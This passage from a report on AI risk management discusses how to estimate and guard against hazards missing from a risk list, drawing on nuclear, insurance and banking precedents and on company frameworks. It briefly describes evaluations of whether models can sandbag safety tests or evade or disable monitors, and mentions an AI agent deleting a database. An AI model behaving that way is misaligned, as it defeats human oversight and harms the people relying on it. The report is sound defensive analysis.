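That is five times the reserve, and it would use up the whole budget even if the listed hazards carried no risk. Neither input seems alarming. Most people would think a team overconfident if it claimed to be 99% sure its list was complete.

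The flawed-argument term in Ord and colleagues covers more than omitted hazards. They distinguish between the theory behind an argument, the model built on it, and the calculations. Arithmetic errors for a listed hazard should be covered by that domain's safety margin, and including them in the reserve as well would count them twice. The reserve should cover models that are too narrow. Their example is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving the isotope lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman.

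Retraction rates give some evidence of how often arguments fail. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. The chance of error also grows with the number of steps in an argument. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

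The analysis was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, and nobody would be here to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed. The accelerator ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw did not mean that the accelerator was dangerous. This is why the second input, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, matters as much as the first.

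Unfortunately, it is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Ord and colleagues say few would dispute how little anyone knows about its value in the case they study, the Large Hadron Collider. They therefore work backwards, and a regulator can do the same. If there is a 10% chance that the list is missing a catastrophic hazard, the reserve of 2 in 100,000 is enough only if the yearly chance of catastrophe in that case is below 1 in 5,000. The company then has to explain why it believes the chance is that low, which is more useful than multiplying two guesses.

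Extra uncertainty could as easily lower a stated risk of 30% as raise it, but a stated risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The correction can never disappear, because no argument is ever certain, but it can shrink. If a second team reaches the same conclusion by an independent route, and each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 1 time in 10,000. The risk in the example then falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, which is well inside the reserve.

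Independence is hard to achieve in AI because two teams may use the same tests, read the same literature and start from the same short list of domains. If there is a 0.5% chance that both have missed the same hazard, the risk rises back to 5 in 100,000. The method fails when analysts cannot give reasons for either input, and it understates the risk when they treat two versions of one argument as independent.

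### Asking experts what they have left out

Where there are no data, the estimate has to rely on expert judgment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. The engineers who worried about the shuttle had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to derive probabilities from experts' qualitative and disputed assessments. When doing nothing is also a choice, they have to use these assessments, however rough.

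The shuttle programme also shows that it matters which experts are asked. In his appendix to the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights before it ended in 2011, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

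Structured methods try to reduce such differences, or at least to expose them. An organiser defines the event precisely, has each expert write down an estimate alone, circulates the reasons, and lets people revise. The organiser then combines the estimates, usually as a weighted average:

$$P = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_k p_k, \qquad w_1 + \dots + w_k = 1.$$

If three experts put the yearly risk from unlisted hazards at 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, their equally weighted average is 34 in 100,000. That is 17 times the reserve, and nearly all of it comes from the highest estimate. Some organisers prefer the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three figures multiplied together. It comes to 2.2 in 100,000, just above the reserve. Because the choice of formula determines whether the same opinions produce a large overrun or a slight one, the organiser should make that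 choice before seeing the answers.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts' estimates by performance. Experts first answer questions in their field to which the organiser knows the answers, and those whose stated ranges fit the facts get more weight. The method fails for unlisted AI catastrophes because there are no such questions about them. As a substitute, a company could ask its experts before each release to predict how many new types of incident will appear in the next six months, then check their predictions against the incident log. This would test how well they judge what the hazard list omits, but only for small omissions.

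Research suggests that people underestimate the risk from causes missing from a list. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments in which people estimated how likely different causes were to stop a car from starting. Experienced mechanics gave a 22% chance to causes other than the battery, the fuel system and the engine. When the researchers split those other causes into named ones, such as the ignition system, their total rose to 44%. The mechanics knew about ignition systems but gave them too little weight when nobody mentioned them. In 1986 Max Henrion and Fischhoff found a similar problem in physics. Published measurements of constants such as the speed of light had error ranges that were too narrow, because physicists had missed some sources of error.

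An organiser can use the design of the mechanics study with a panel of AI experts. Half the panel estimates the risk from "all unlisted hazards", and the other half estimates it for a dozen classes of unlisted hazard plus a remainder. A large gap between the two totals shows that the answers depend heavily on the wording. The mechanics' answers don't justify doubling every expert's figure for "anything else", because the mechanics were forgetting things they knew, whereas AI experts must also allow for things that nobody knows.

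An expert's doubt about an estimate can also matter more than the estimate itself. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) treats an expert's claim and the expert's confidence in it as separate quantities. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the yearly risk from unlisted hazards is below 1 in 100,000. This leaves a 1% chance that the claim is wrong, and sets no limit on the risk if it is. In the worst case, a catastrophe would then be certain, making the overall risk just over 1 in 100. The claim allows a risk of up to 1 in 100,000, which is half the reserve, so the expert would need to be about 99.999% sure to keep the worst-case total within the reserve. Few would accept the worst case as realistic, but replacing it requires an estimate of the risk when the expert is wrong, which is the second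 input in the formula of Ord and colleagues.

### Loadings and capital for what the model leaves out

Insurers and banks face a similar problem every year, and their regulators have written rules for it. The EU's Solvency II rules require an insurer's best estimate of the claims it will pay to be the probability-weighted average of its future cash flows. Past claims alone give the wrong average because they leave out expensive events that are possible but haven't happened yet. Actuaries therefore add an amount, called a loading, for "events not in data".

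They have two common ways to calculate it. One is to write down plausible missing events, such as a court ruling that makes a whole class of old policies more expensive, and multiply the probability of each by its cost. The other is to assume that past claims show only part of the range of possible outcomes, say everything up to the 99th percentile, and to scale up:

$$\text{loading factor} = \frac{\text{average over all outcomes}}{\text{average over the outcomes the data could show}}.$$

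The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. With a lognormal distribution, a standard choice for insurance claims, a spread parameter of 1 gives a loading of 9%, while a spread of 2 gives 58%. The data are not enough to determine which spread is right, because the two curves differ mostly in the part the data don't cover.

The international banking rules known as the Basel framework take a blunter approach to trading risks. A bank may include a risk factor, such as the price of an obscure bond, in its own model only if it has enough real prices for it. One version of the test requires at least 24 in the past year, with no 90-day period containing fewer than four. If the factor fails, the bank must hold capital against a stress scenario at least as severe as the standard for modelled risks. If the supervisor doesn't accept the scenario, the bank must assume the maximum possible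 loss. British supervisors also require banks to look regularly for risks missing from their main models of trading losses and to hold capital for them.

These rules mostly concern risks that somebody has named but cannot measure, so their closest counterpart in AI is a watch list. For operational risk, which includes fraud, system failures and other losses that banks find hard to foresee, the Basel framework now bases the capital requirement on the bank's size. It takes a measure of the bank's income and activity and requires 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the amount from there to €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. A bank that measures €2 billion starts with a requirement of €270 million, which may then change with its record of losses. An earlier version of the framework let banks model operational risk themselves, but regulators dropped that option partly because banks'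 methods differed so much that nobody could compare the results.

### What AI regulators can borrow

The most useful idea in the banking rules is that an unmeasured risk counts against the bank by default. An AI regulator could count each hazard on a company's watch list as a fixed amount against the reserve, such as 1 in 100,000 per year, until the company produces an estimate that the regulator accepts. With a reserve of 2 in 100,000, a third unmeasured hazard would put the company over its limit. A company might respond by keeping hazards off its watch list, so the regulator would need the power to add them. Following the rule for operational risk, the regulator could also raise the default amount as the number of users and the access that models have increase. These are crude measures of danger, but a company can't lower them by choosing more optimistic assumptions.

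The insurers' arithmetic is harder to apply to AI. A loading scales up an estimate based on past claims, but AI has no history of catastrophic losses to base one on. AI also changes faster than hazards such as house fires, and a model released this year may do things that no earlier model could. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus on frontier AI to this speed of change. A loading that was about right for one generation of models could be far too small for the next.

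The targets also differ by a factor of 250. Solvency II requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, and that yearly probability of 1 in 200 is 250 times the illustrative reserve. Even with decades of claims data, insurers already struggle to check their models at the 1-in-200 level.

Insurance depends above all on pooling. An insurer with 100,000 houses on its books can predict the yearly cost of fires quite well because fires in distant houses are mostly independent. When many losses can happen together, as with earthquakes, the insurer caps its payouts or passes some of the risk to other companies. A flaw in a widely used AI model can affect every user at once, and there is no larger group to share the loss of an entire society. A bank's capital can also pay for a loss after it happens, whereas the reserve in a risk budget is only an allowance and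 compensates nobody. Leaving part of that reserve unused doesn't make a catastrophe less severe.

### What the numbers can support

An analyst can still estimate a range for the risk by varying the inputs across values that informed people would defend. The table does this for Ord and colleagues' formula. The results are annual chances in 100,000, the same unit as the reserve of 2 and the total budget of 10.

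| Chance that the list lacks a catastrophic hazard | Yearly chance of catastrophe if so: 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |

Suppose a company's analysts and its outside critics agree that the chance of a gap in the list is between 10% and 50%, and that such a gap, if it exists, would carry a yearly chance of catastrophe between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The yearly risk from a gap is then between 1 and 50 in 100,000. The reserve is near the bottom of that range, so the company cannot claim that the risk fits within the reserve. The regulator cannot solve this by enlarging the reserve, because the top of the range is five times the whole budget.

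The range also shows where to direct effort. Across it, the chance of a gap varies by a factor of five and the chance of catastrophe through the gap by a factor of ten. Finding more hazards lowers the first, while limiting what any model can do before someone notices and stops it lowers the second, even if nobody knows what the hazard is.

A second estimate from a different method can narrow the range or expose a mistake. If new types of incident appear in the log every month, an analyst who gives a 1% chance that the list has a gap should have to explain why none of the types still to come could be catastrophic. If a company claims a total risk of one in a billion, the regulator can ask how sure it is of its own argument. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same few people may have supplied the guesses for all of them. If every figure is below the reserve,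 the company has shown only that the risk is low if its guesses are right.

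## Choosing safeguards that do not depend on naming the hazard

Even if a company cannot identify an unlisted hazard, it can limit how many people the hazard reaches, how fast the harm spreads and how long it lasts. It can release a model in stages, restrict the model's access to other systems, protect the weights, watch for unexpected effects and be ready to withdraw the model. A catch-all clause would usually require these measures, which make it less likely that a gap in the hazard list leads to a catastrophe.

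Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests. Testers have no specific test for an unnamed hazard, so protection against it has to come mostly from how the company builds, releases and runs the model.

### How US nuclear regulators treat omissions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has guidance on a similar problem. Reactor operators use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which traces how equipment failures, human errors and outside events could combine to damage a reactor's core, and estimates how often each combination would occur. Every such assessment leaves things out. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) separates the omissions that analysts know about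 from those they don't.

A nuclear plant operator may know that its risk analysis leaves out earthquakes, or accidents that happen while the reactor is shut down. It can add the missing part or carry out a bounding analysis, in which it takes the worst credible outcome, makes sure it has not understated the likelihood, and shows that the effect on total risk would still be negligible. If the analysis lacks something the decision requires and the operator doesn't justify the omission, NRC staff will probably reject an application based on it. An AI company could also use a bounding analysis for a hazard on its watch list. For example, it could assume that its model flies drones perfectly, then work out how much harm people could do with the drones they could plausibly obtain.

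Analysts cannot do a bounding analysis for an omission that nobody knows about, because nobody can describe its worst outcome. Drouin and colleagues therefore use bounding only for known omissions and other methods, such as safety margins, for unknown ones. The division isn't exact, since their examples of known omissions include failure mechanisms that nobody has recognised as possible.

The main protection against hazards that a risk assessment unknowingly omits is defence in depth, which uses several layers that each prevent an accident or limit its damage. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a guide for operators who want to change a nuclear plant's design or operation, describes it as an effective way to allow for "unknown and unforeseen failure mechanisms". The first layer is a sturdy design that makes dangerous events less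 likely. The second prevents core damage if such an event occurs, and the third contains the radioactive material if the second fails. The fourth protects the public from any release, for instance by siting plants where few people live and by planning evacuations.

The later layers work even if nobody has identified the cause of the failure. A containment building is meant to hold in radioactive gas regardless of what damaged the core. A physical safety margin has the same advantage. A pipe that can withstand twice its normal pressure will survive a 50% surge even if nobody foresaw the cause. A margin for error in a risk estimate lacks this advantage. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) considers a margin in the probability itself, which is closer to a reserve than to a physical margin.

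Layers of protection help much less if they all fail together. The NRC expects operators to keep a reasonable balance among layers, to preserve redundancy, independence and diversity, and not to rely too much on procedures to make up for weaker equipment. By this standard, two content filters built on the same AI model are a poor combination, because a request that gets past one may get past both. A company that puts nearly all its effort into testing before release is also poorly balanced, because it has few other safeguards if the tests miss something.

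The NRC also limits how much risk each change can add. It will consider a change that adds less than 1 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage, usually without asking for the plant's total chance. If the change adds between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the operator must show that the total is below 1 in 10,000. The agency would not normally consider a larger increase. It chose this policy over a more generous one because of uncertainty and because new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry.

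This caution has drawbacks. According to NRC (1999), the main strengths of traditional regulation are its large base of experience and its caution ("what if we are wrong"), and its main weakness is that it cannot quantify how much each component or action matters. When the NRC reviewed the history of defence in depth, it also found purposes other than compensating for omissions, so people can invoke the idea for many reasons. The NRC's *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* records a complaint from the agency's advisers about "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" that blocked changes supported by risk analysis. For example, regulators had been reluctant to develop new leakage limits for steam generator tubes because the tubes were part of the barriers. A drafter can reduce this problem by stating what each layer is for and what evidence would justify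 relaxing it.

A more basic limit of the reactor precedent is that AI hazards do not all end in the same way. Nearly all of the worst reactor accidents end with radioactive material escaping, so one containment building can protect against many unforeseen causes. An AI company needs several safeguards that each block a different route to harm.

### Limiting how far harm can spread

Meta defines five levels of deployment: to staff only, to a few vetted outsiders, to a small percentage of product users, to everyone through Meta's products, and to anyone who downloads the weights. A company that moves through such levels one at a time can limit how many people an unexpected harm affects. Suppose 10,000 people use a model and none suffers a particular harm. By the rule of three, the rate of that harm is probably below 3 in 10,000 users. The company should then expect at most about 30 cases if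 the next stage has 100,000 users, but it could face 3,000 if it goes straight to 10 million.

The calculation works only for harms that grow in proportion to the number of users and appear soon enough for someone to notice. A company can't wait five years at each stage to catch slow harms, but it can keep following its first users, who will usually show the effects before later users do. Staged public release also does little about dangers inside the company. Meta thinks loss of control may be about as likely with internal use as with any other type of deployment.

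Access limits restrict which tools a model can use, what it can change and how fast it can act. They are most useful against harms that require broad access or fast action. If an unforeseen harm doubles every day and the company takes ten days to stop it, the harm grows 1,024-fold. If a limit on the model's speed lengthens the doubling time to two days, the harm grows only 32-fold, and the limit works even if nobody knew the cause in advance. Access limits do little about harm through ordinary conversation, such as bad advice that millions of people follow. Vetting users keeps out some attackers but doesn't prevent accidents.

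Topic filters depend on naming the hazard. In Meta's example standard for models above its lowest risk tier, a model must refuse or respond safely to at least 80% of requests that could support work on biological weapons, and at least 40% under typical attacks on its safeguards. Even a perfect score would not protect against an unlisted hazard in another field, such as a fleet of refrigeration plants switching off together.

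### Keeping the ability to reverse course

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or access limits, and nobody can withdraw the copy. Weight security therefore protects most of the other safeguards, and it covers every hazard that depends on theft, whatever the thief intends. It has no effect on harm by paying customers or authorized employees. Meta promises tighter control of weights in both of its upper tiers, but in the critical tier it promises to prevent theft and tampering only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

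A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, and anyone can train the model further. Meta allows for further training when it tests models for open release, but testers mostly try to bring out the dangerous abilities they know about. Meta also argues that open release lets outsiders inspect a model, and they may find a hazard that the developer missed. By then, the developer can warn people but can't withdraw the model. Open release should therefore be the last stage, after a long period in which the company could still have withdrawn the model.

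Broad monitoring can reveal hazards that nobody was looking for. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical activities in its AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from its published principles. Such logs are especially useful for unlisted hazards because the company can search past records for signs of a hazard once someone has named it. But logs of a model's actions show little about their effects, so a company also needs reports from hospitals, grid operators and others who would see those effects.

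Once a problem is found, someone has to act on it. Meta has an incident response programme that collects reports from inside and outside the company, and it promises to update a model's published risk assessment promptly if a major incident materially changes that assessment. Withdrawing a model can stop further harm from almost any hazard if the company notices in time and controls every copy. Withdrawal can also harm customers who depend on the model, so a company should keep an older model ready to take over and rehearse the switch.

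The table shows how these safeguards apply to the earlier examples of the electricity grid and the kidney damage, and to a stolen model that someone uses to build a weapon nobody foresaw.

| Safeguard | Sudden swing in electricity demand | Kidney damage after five years | Weapon built with a stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Limits the swing, but a small trial looks harmless | Limits the number of patients if the company expands slowly | No help |
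| Access limits | Cap the power the model can switch at once | Help if a doctor must approve each change | No help after the theft |
| Weight security | No help | No help | Prevents the theft if it works |
| Monitoring | Needs data from the grid | Needs medical records | May detect the theft, but not the later use |
| Withdrawal | Prevents further swings | Prevents new damage but doesn't heal patients | Impossible |

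### Whether listed thresholds warn of unlisted dangers

One argument for a short list of hazards is that AI capabilities rise together. A model that can help design a pathogen is probably also better at planning, coding and persuasion, so crossing a threshold for biological weapons might be a sign of dangers that nobody has listed.

Thresholds for listed hazards may give some warning of unlisted ones. Meta associates biological and chemical weapons with abilities such as graduate-level science and explaining technical material to non-experts, which have many other uses. Once a model codes well enough, Meta would typically test it for cybersecurity risks as well. A threshold for automated AI research would probably give the best general warning. Anthropic notes that such research could speed up AI progress so much that all the threats on its list "(and more)" develop very quickly.

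But even perfect correlation doesn't guarantee a timely warning. Suppose both biological skill and some unlisted ability rise exactly in step with a general capability score. Models cross the listed biological threshold at a score of 150, but the unlisted ability becomes dangerous at 140. Models scoring between 140 and 150 are then dangerous but trigger no warning. The warning is timely only if models reach the listed threshold before the unlisted ability becomes dangerous, and nobody can check that order for a hazard they haven't identified.

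Correlation is also weaker when an ability depends on special training data or a new tool, and it is irrelevant when the danger comes from how people deploy the model. The AI agent that deleted a company's database, for example, needed no unusual ability.

A timely warning helps only if it triggers a safeguard that works against the unlisted hazard. If a Meta model reaches the high tier because of its biological capabilities, Meta may train it to refuse dangerous biological requests and must tighten control of its weights. The refusals protect only against biological misuse, but tighter control of the weights guards against theft for any purpose. A drafter who relies on correlated capabilities should therefore list the safeguards that each threshold triggers and count only the general ones as protection against unlisted hazards.

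### Defining loss of control by what fails

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have significant effects in the real world, and have no feasible way to recover that power. It thinks many of the harms that could result may be impossible to foresee, so it looks for failures of the mechanisms that keep AI under control instead of trying to list those harms. Its research suggests that many routes to harm involve the failure of the same few mechanisms.

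Meta currently covers two of them, the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it in operation. Testers first check whether a model can do certain fairly simple things, such as complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, change its performance on safety tests, or carry out a second, conflicting task alongside its main one. If it can do any of these, they run harder tests, such as whether it can identify a monitoring system and evade or disable it without detection. For evasion, the model also meets the harder standard if Meta can't rule out the ability with reasonable confidence.

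The approach doesn't require predicting what an uncontrolled model would do. Meta assumes that such a model would eventually cause catastrophic harm, because it doesn't think the model would always perform as intended. This assumption may overstate the danger of some failures, but if people wait for proof of the harm, it may be too late to prevent it.

The approach has limits. Meta still keeps two other mechanisms, human oversight capacity and containment, on its watch list. Its monitoring scenarios involve an AI that disables or evades a monitor, so they don't cover a monitor that records the wrong things. Above all, many hazards don't require any loss of control. In the electricity example, each owner could have switched off the model at any time but had no reason to.

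A drafter can extend the method by listing the controls that safety depends on and setting a minimum standard for each. For example, if the company could no longer withdraw a model within 24 hours, it would have to stop expanding access until it could, even if nobody had described a hazard.

### General triggers and false alarms

A company also has to decide when to apply stronger safeguards if no listed threshold requires them. The simplest trigger is training compute. Meta brings a new model under its framework if training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, even if the model isn't expected to be unusually capable. Staff can easily check this before release. But the trigger covers every sufficiently large model, dangerous or not, and misses smaller models that become dangerous through better training or new tools. Meta's second criterion is based on capability, but it applies to the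 listed domains.

Triggers based on the speed of progress produce fewer alarms but may come late. Anthropic's new trigger is a doubling in the rate of AI progress, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest earlier rate over at least three generations of models. In its example, normal progress is a ninefold increase in effective compute per year, so a doubled rate would be an 81-fold increase per year. At the normal rate, Anthropic's old trigger of a fourfold increase would be met about every seven and a half months, while the new one would never be met. The new trigger also requires that automated research be a plausible cause of the faster progress.

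Meta has a related test for whether AI progress is speeding up. It checks whether models reach the top of at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields within six months of the benchmarks' publication. One easy benchmark can't cause a false alarm, but the test can't detect faster progress in a field without new benchmarks.

An unusual jump in a broad capability index could give an earlier warning. Suppose a company predicts each model's score, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. An alarm set 4 points above the prediction would go off for about 2.3% of ordinary models. With ten new models a year, that is one false alarm about every four years. An alarm set 2 points above would go off for about 16% of ordinary models, or more than once a year.

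If dangerous models are rare, even the stricter alarm would usually be wrong when it goes off. Nobody knows the real rates, but if 1 model in 500 had a serious unlisted hazard and the alarm caught half of these, there would be about 23 false alarms for every correct one.

A broad index can also obscure a large gain on a single test. If the index is the average of 50 tests and a model's score on one of them rises from 10% to 90%, the index rises by only 1.6 points. The company could set a separate alarm for each test, but with a 2.3% false alarm rate per test and independent errors, about two-thirds of ordinary models would set off at least one. These alarms are therefore better suited to prompting a closer look or lengthening a release stage than to stopping development.

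### The cost of holding a model back

Delaying a model because of an unspecified risk also delays its benefits. Patients may wait longer for a treatment, and security teams may wait longer for a tool that finds flaws in their software. Meta points out that benefits are as hard to quantify as risks, and that the two often appear at different times.

A rough calculation can still show whether some safeguards are worth their cost. The earlier example put the yearly risk from a gap in the hazard list between 1 and 50 in 100,000. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is between $10 million and $500 million a year. A safeguard that costs $4 million a year and halves the risk is worthwhile even at the lowest estimate. Even at the highest estimate, a delay that only removes one year's risk is not worth $600 million in lost benefits.

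The result depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe. If the loss were $100 trillion, the expected loss would be at least $1 billion a year, and the same delay could be worthwhile across the whole range. But a delay reduces an unknown risk only if the company uses the time to learn something or improve its safeguards, so it should say in advance what it will do during the delay and when the delay will end.

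Competition also makes it harder for one developer to pause. Anthropic argues that if others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe, though it says this situation has not yet arisen. The argument is stronger against a long pause than against weight security, logging or a rehearsed withdrawal, which a company can introduce without falling far behind. Anthropic also benefits from continuing, so outsiders should ask for evidence that competitors would take its place if it paused.

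A company can sometimes reduce the downsides of a delay by giving some users early access. For a model with strong hacking skills, Meta would consider starting with defenders such as major software providers and security services. Choosing early users is harder for an unlisted hazard, because nobody knows who the defenders would be. The company could instead start with users who are likely to notice odd results and report them quickly, such as hospitals that already track drug side effects.

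## Searching for new hazards and adding them to the list

General safeguards limit the harm from a hazard nobody has identified, but once someone identifies it, a specific remedy is often cheaper and more effective. In the electricity example, after an engineer described the problem, a random delay of up to 15 minutes was enough to fix it. Horizon scanning, a regular and organised search for new hazards, should produce more such descriptions and ensure that someone acts on them.

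Few companies seem to search methodically for new hazards. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The Frontier Model Forum mentions only that "some developers" research unknown or emerging risks. A company needs a procedure for gathering signs of possible new hazards, screening them, modelling the plausible ones, deciding what to do about each, and recording each decision and the reasons for it.

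### Where signals come from

A signal is any observation suggesting that a hazard is missing from the list. One source of signals is open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for any serious harm, not only harms in preset categories. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that both company staff and outsiders do this. The testers need a systematic method, relevant expertise, and enough time and access to the model. The company should also promise not to interfere with or suppress outsiders' findings.

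Testers should look for new routes to listed harms as well as for new harms. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that can read very long documents. It can help with biological weapons by using material that the user supplies, as well as what it learned in training. Analysts who miss this second route will overestimate how much protection comes from removing dangerous papers from the training data.

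Signs of new hazards also come from outside testing. The Forum suggests studying how people use released models and consulting experts from fields that the framework doesn't yet cover. Meta also draws on research literature, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) adds expert forecasts and information from other developers, because fixed tests are unlikely to detect every risk reliably. A company needs several of these sources because each one misses some hazards.

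| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended red teaming | Odd behaviour before release | Effects that need many users or many years |
| Use of released models | Uses that nobody planned | Misuse that people hide |
| Incidents and near misses | Routes that already exist | Hazards that give no small warning |
| Experts from other fields | Weak points in hospitals, power grids and so on | What the newest models can do |
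| Research literature | Known mechanisms and old warnings | Anything too recent for publication |

Meta holds periodic workshops where it uses signals to identify candidate hazards. Its own experts and, where relevant, outside specialists look for new catastrophic outcomes or new routes to known ones, and the company then designs tests for what they find. For some types of risk, government officials have to take part because they have the necessary knowledge. Meta also uses the workshops to judge whether models with new capabilities may pose new risks.

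A workshop tends to find hazards that its participants already know about. Virologists and security researchers will add detail to hazards already on the list, while a hospital pharmacist or a grid engineer may add a new one. The Forum recommends working backward from possible catastrophes to how AI could cause them, and forward from AI's abilities to possible harm. To find unlisted hazards, it also helps to look at the model's access and ask what it can control now that it couldn't a year ago.

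### What open-ended testing has found

Campos and colleagues consider OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, a good foundation for this kind of search. In 2024, OpenAI gave early versions to more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and worked in four phases from March to June. Their tasks included exploring new abilities and looking for novel risks. During testing, the model occasionally began to imitate the user's voice. OpenAI added a program that stops the output if the voice is not an approved one.

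A fixed list of harmful questions would probably have missed that discovery, although it was far from a catastrophe. In the coding-agent study described earlier, testers needed thousands of sessions to show that new types of failure had become uncommon, but a new type of failure need not be catastrophic. No developer appears to have published how many hours of open-ended testing it takes to find one potentially catastrophic hazard, so a search that finds none is weak evidence that none remain.

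A company can work out what a search could have found. If a behaviour appears in 1 session in 1,000, then 3,000 independent sessions have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once. If testers recognise it only half the time, they need 6,000 sessions for the same chance of catching it. A hazard that arises only when 20,000 copies act together won't appear in any number of sessions with a single copy.

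Frameworks rarely give enough detail for such a calculation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 10% for identifying unknown risks. The developer praised its "strong network" of internal red teamers but did not commit to a process for finding new risk domains or changed risks within existing domains. To score higher, the developer would have to make that commitment and describe the team's methods and expertise.

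### From a signal to a decision

Suppose a company studies how customers use its model and finds that 400 hospitals let the model order medicines without a buyer checking each order. It also finds that in one region, a false rumour of a shortage led every copy of the model to order three months' extra stock on the same morning. Wholesalers ran out of one drug for two days, but nobody died.

At the screening stage, staff need to ask only whether the route could lead to a catastrophe and whether an existing threshold already covers it. The usual criteria for listing a hazard are too strict for this stage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI requires a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. A new hazard will often fail on "measurable" because nobody has built a test for it yet, so a company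 that applied all five criteria to raw signals would discard many of the hazards it was looking for. OpenAI can study a capability that fails this way in its research categories, for which it is developing threat models and tests, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains.

Screening need not take much staff time. If 600 signals arrive in a quarter and each takes ten minutes, screening takes 100 hours. If 30 of them then need a day's study each and three need four weeks of modelling each, the whole process takes about 820 hours, which is less than two full-time staff work in a quarter.

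The larger danger is that a hurried reader dismisses an important signal. To check for this, a second person can review a random tenth of the rejected signals. If that person reviews 57 of 570 and finds 2 that deserved study, there are probably about 20 among the 570, and the company should review all 570 again.

Campos and colleagues suggest several rounds of review, each more thorough than the last. An early round might use a fishbone diagram, which sorts the possible causes of an event into groups such as software, suppliers and staff. Later rounds use event trees, which work forward from a starting event, and fault trees, which work backward from the harm. For the hospital orders, the team estimates

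- a 1 in 5 chance per year of a scare about an essential drug;
- a 1 in 10 chance that the copies then empty the wholesalers;
- a 1 in 50 chance that emergency rationing fails;
- a 1 in 50 chance that the shortage then kills at least 1,000 people.

If each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the yearly risk is

$$0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.000008,$$

or 0.8 in 100,000. These are invented guesses, and errors multiply. If the team has underestimated two of the steps by a factor of three each, the risk is 7.2 in 100,000.

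Within 60 days of screening, people with no role in the release should decide whether to give the hazard a threshold, put it on the watch list with interim precautions and a deadline, refer it to another process or public body that accepts it, or close the case. In this example, they list automatic ordering of essential goods as a hazard. The model may order up to a normal month's supply, and a human buyer must approve anything above that.

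Campos and colleagues would let a company leave out a risk known from the literature only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and would require the company to justify the decision in writing. The written reasons are valuable, but scientists seldom agree about a hazard described only last month. If the rule applied to every signal, the company could close almost none of them. A more workable rule would let the company close a signal if it gives its reasons and names a fact that would reopen the case.

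The company records the decision in a risk register. In the register that Campos and colleagues propose, each entry lists the person responsible, the risk before and after safeguards, the measurements to watch, the status of the safeguards, and a plan with dates. For horizon scanning, the register should also include the original signal and every case the company closed. Otherwise a later team may dismiss a warning without knowing that earlier teams had repeatedly dismissed it.

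The search also has to fit the development schedule. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most risk work before the final training run, when there is more time to build safeguards and less pressure from release dates. But open-ended testing requires a trained model, so it tends to reveal unexpected hazards late. If a company leaves no gap between this testing and the release, it has no time to address any hazards the testers find before the model is released.

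### How often to search

If models' abilities double every $D$ months, then over an interval of $T$ months they grow by a factor of

$$2^{T/D}.$$

One useful measure of a model's ability is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews and about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. The table shows the growth for shorter and longer doubling times.

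| Doubling time | Yearly review | Half-yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
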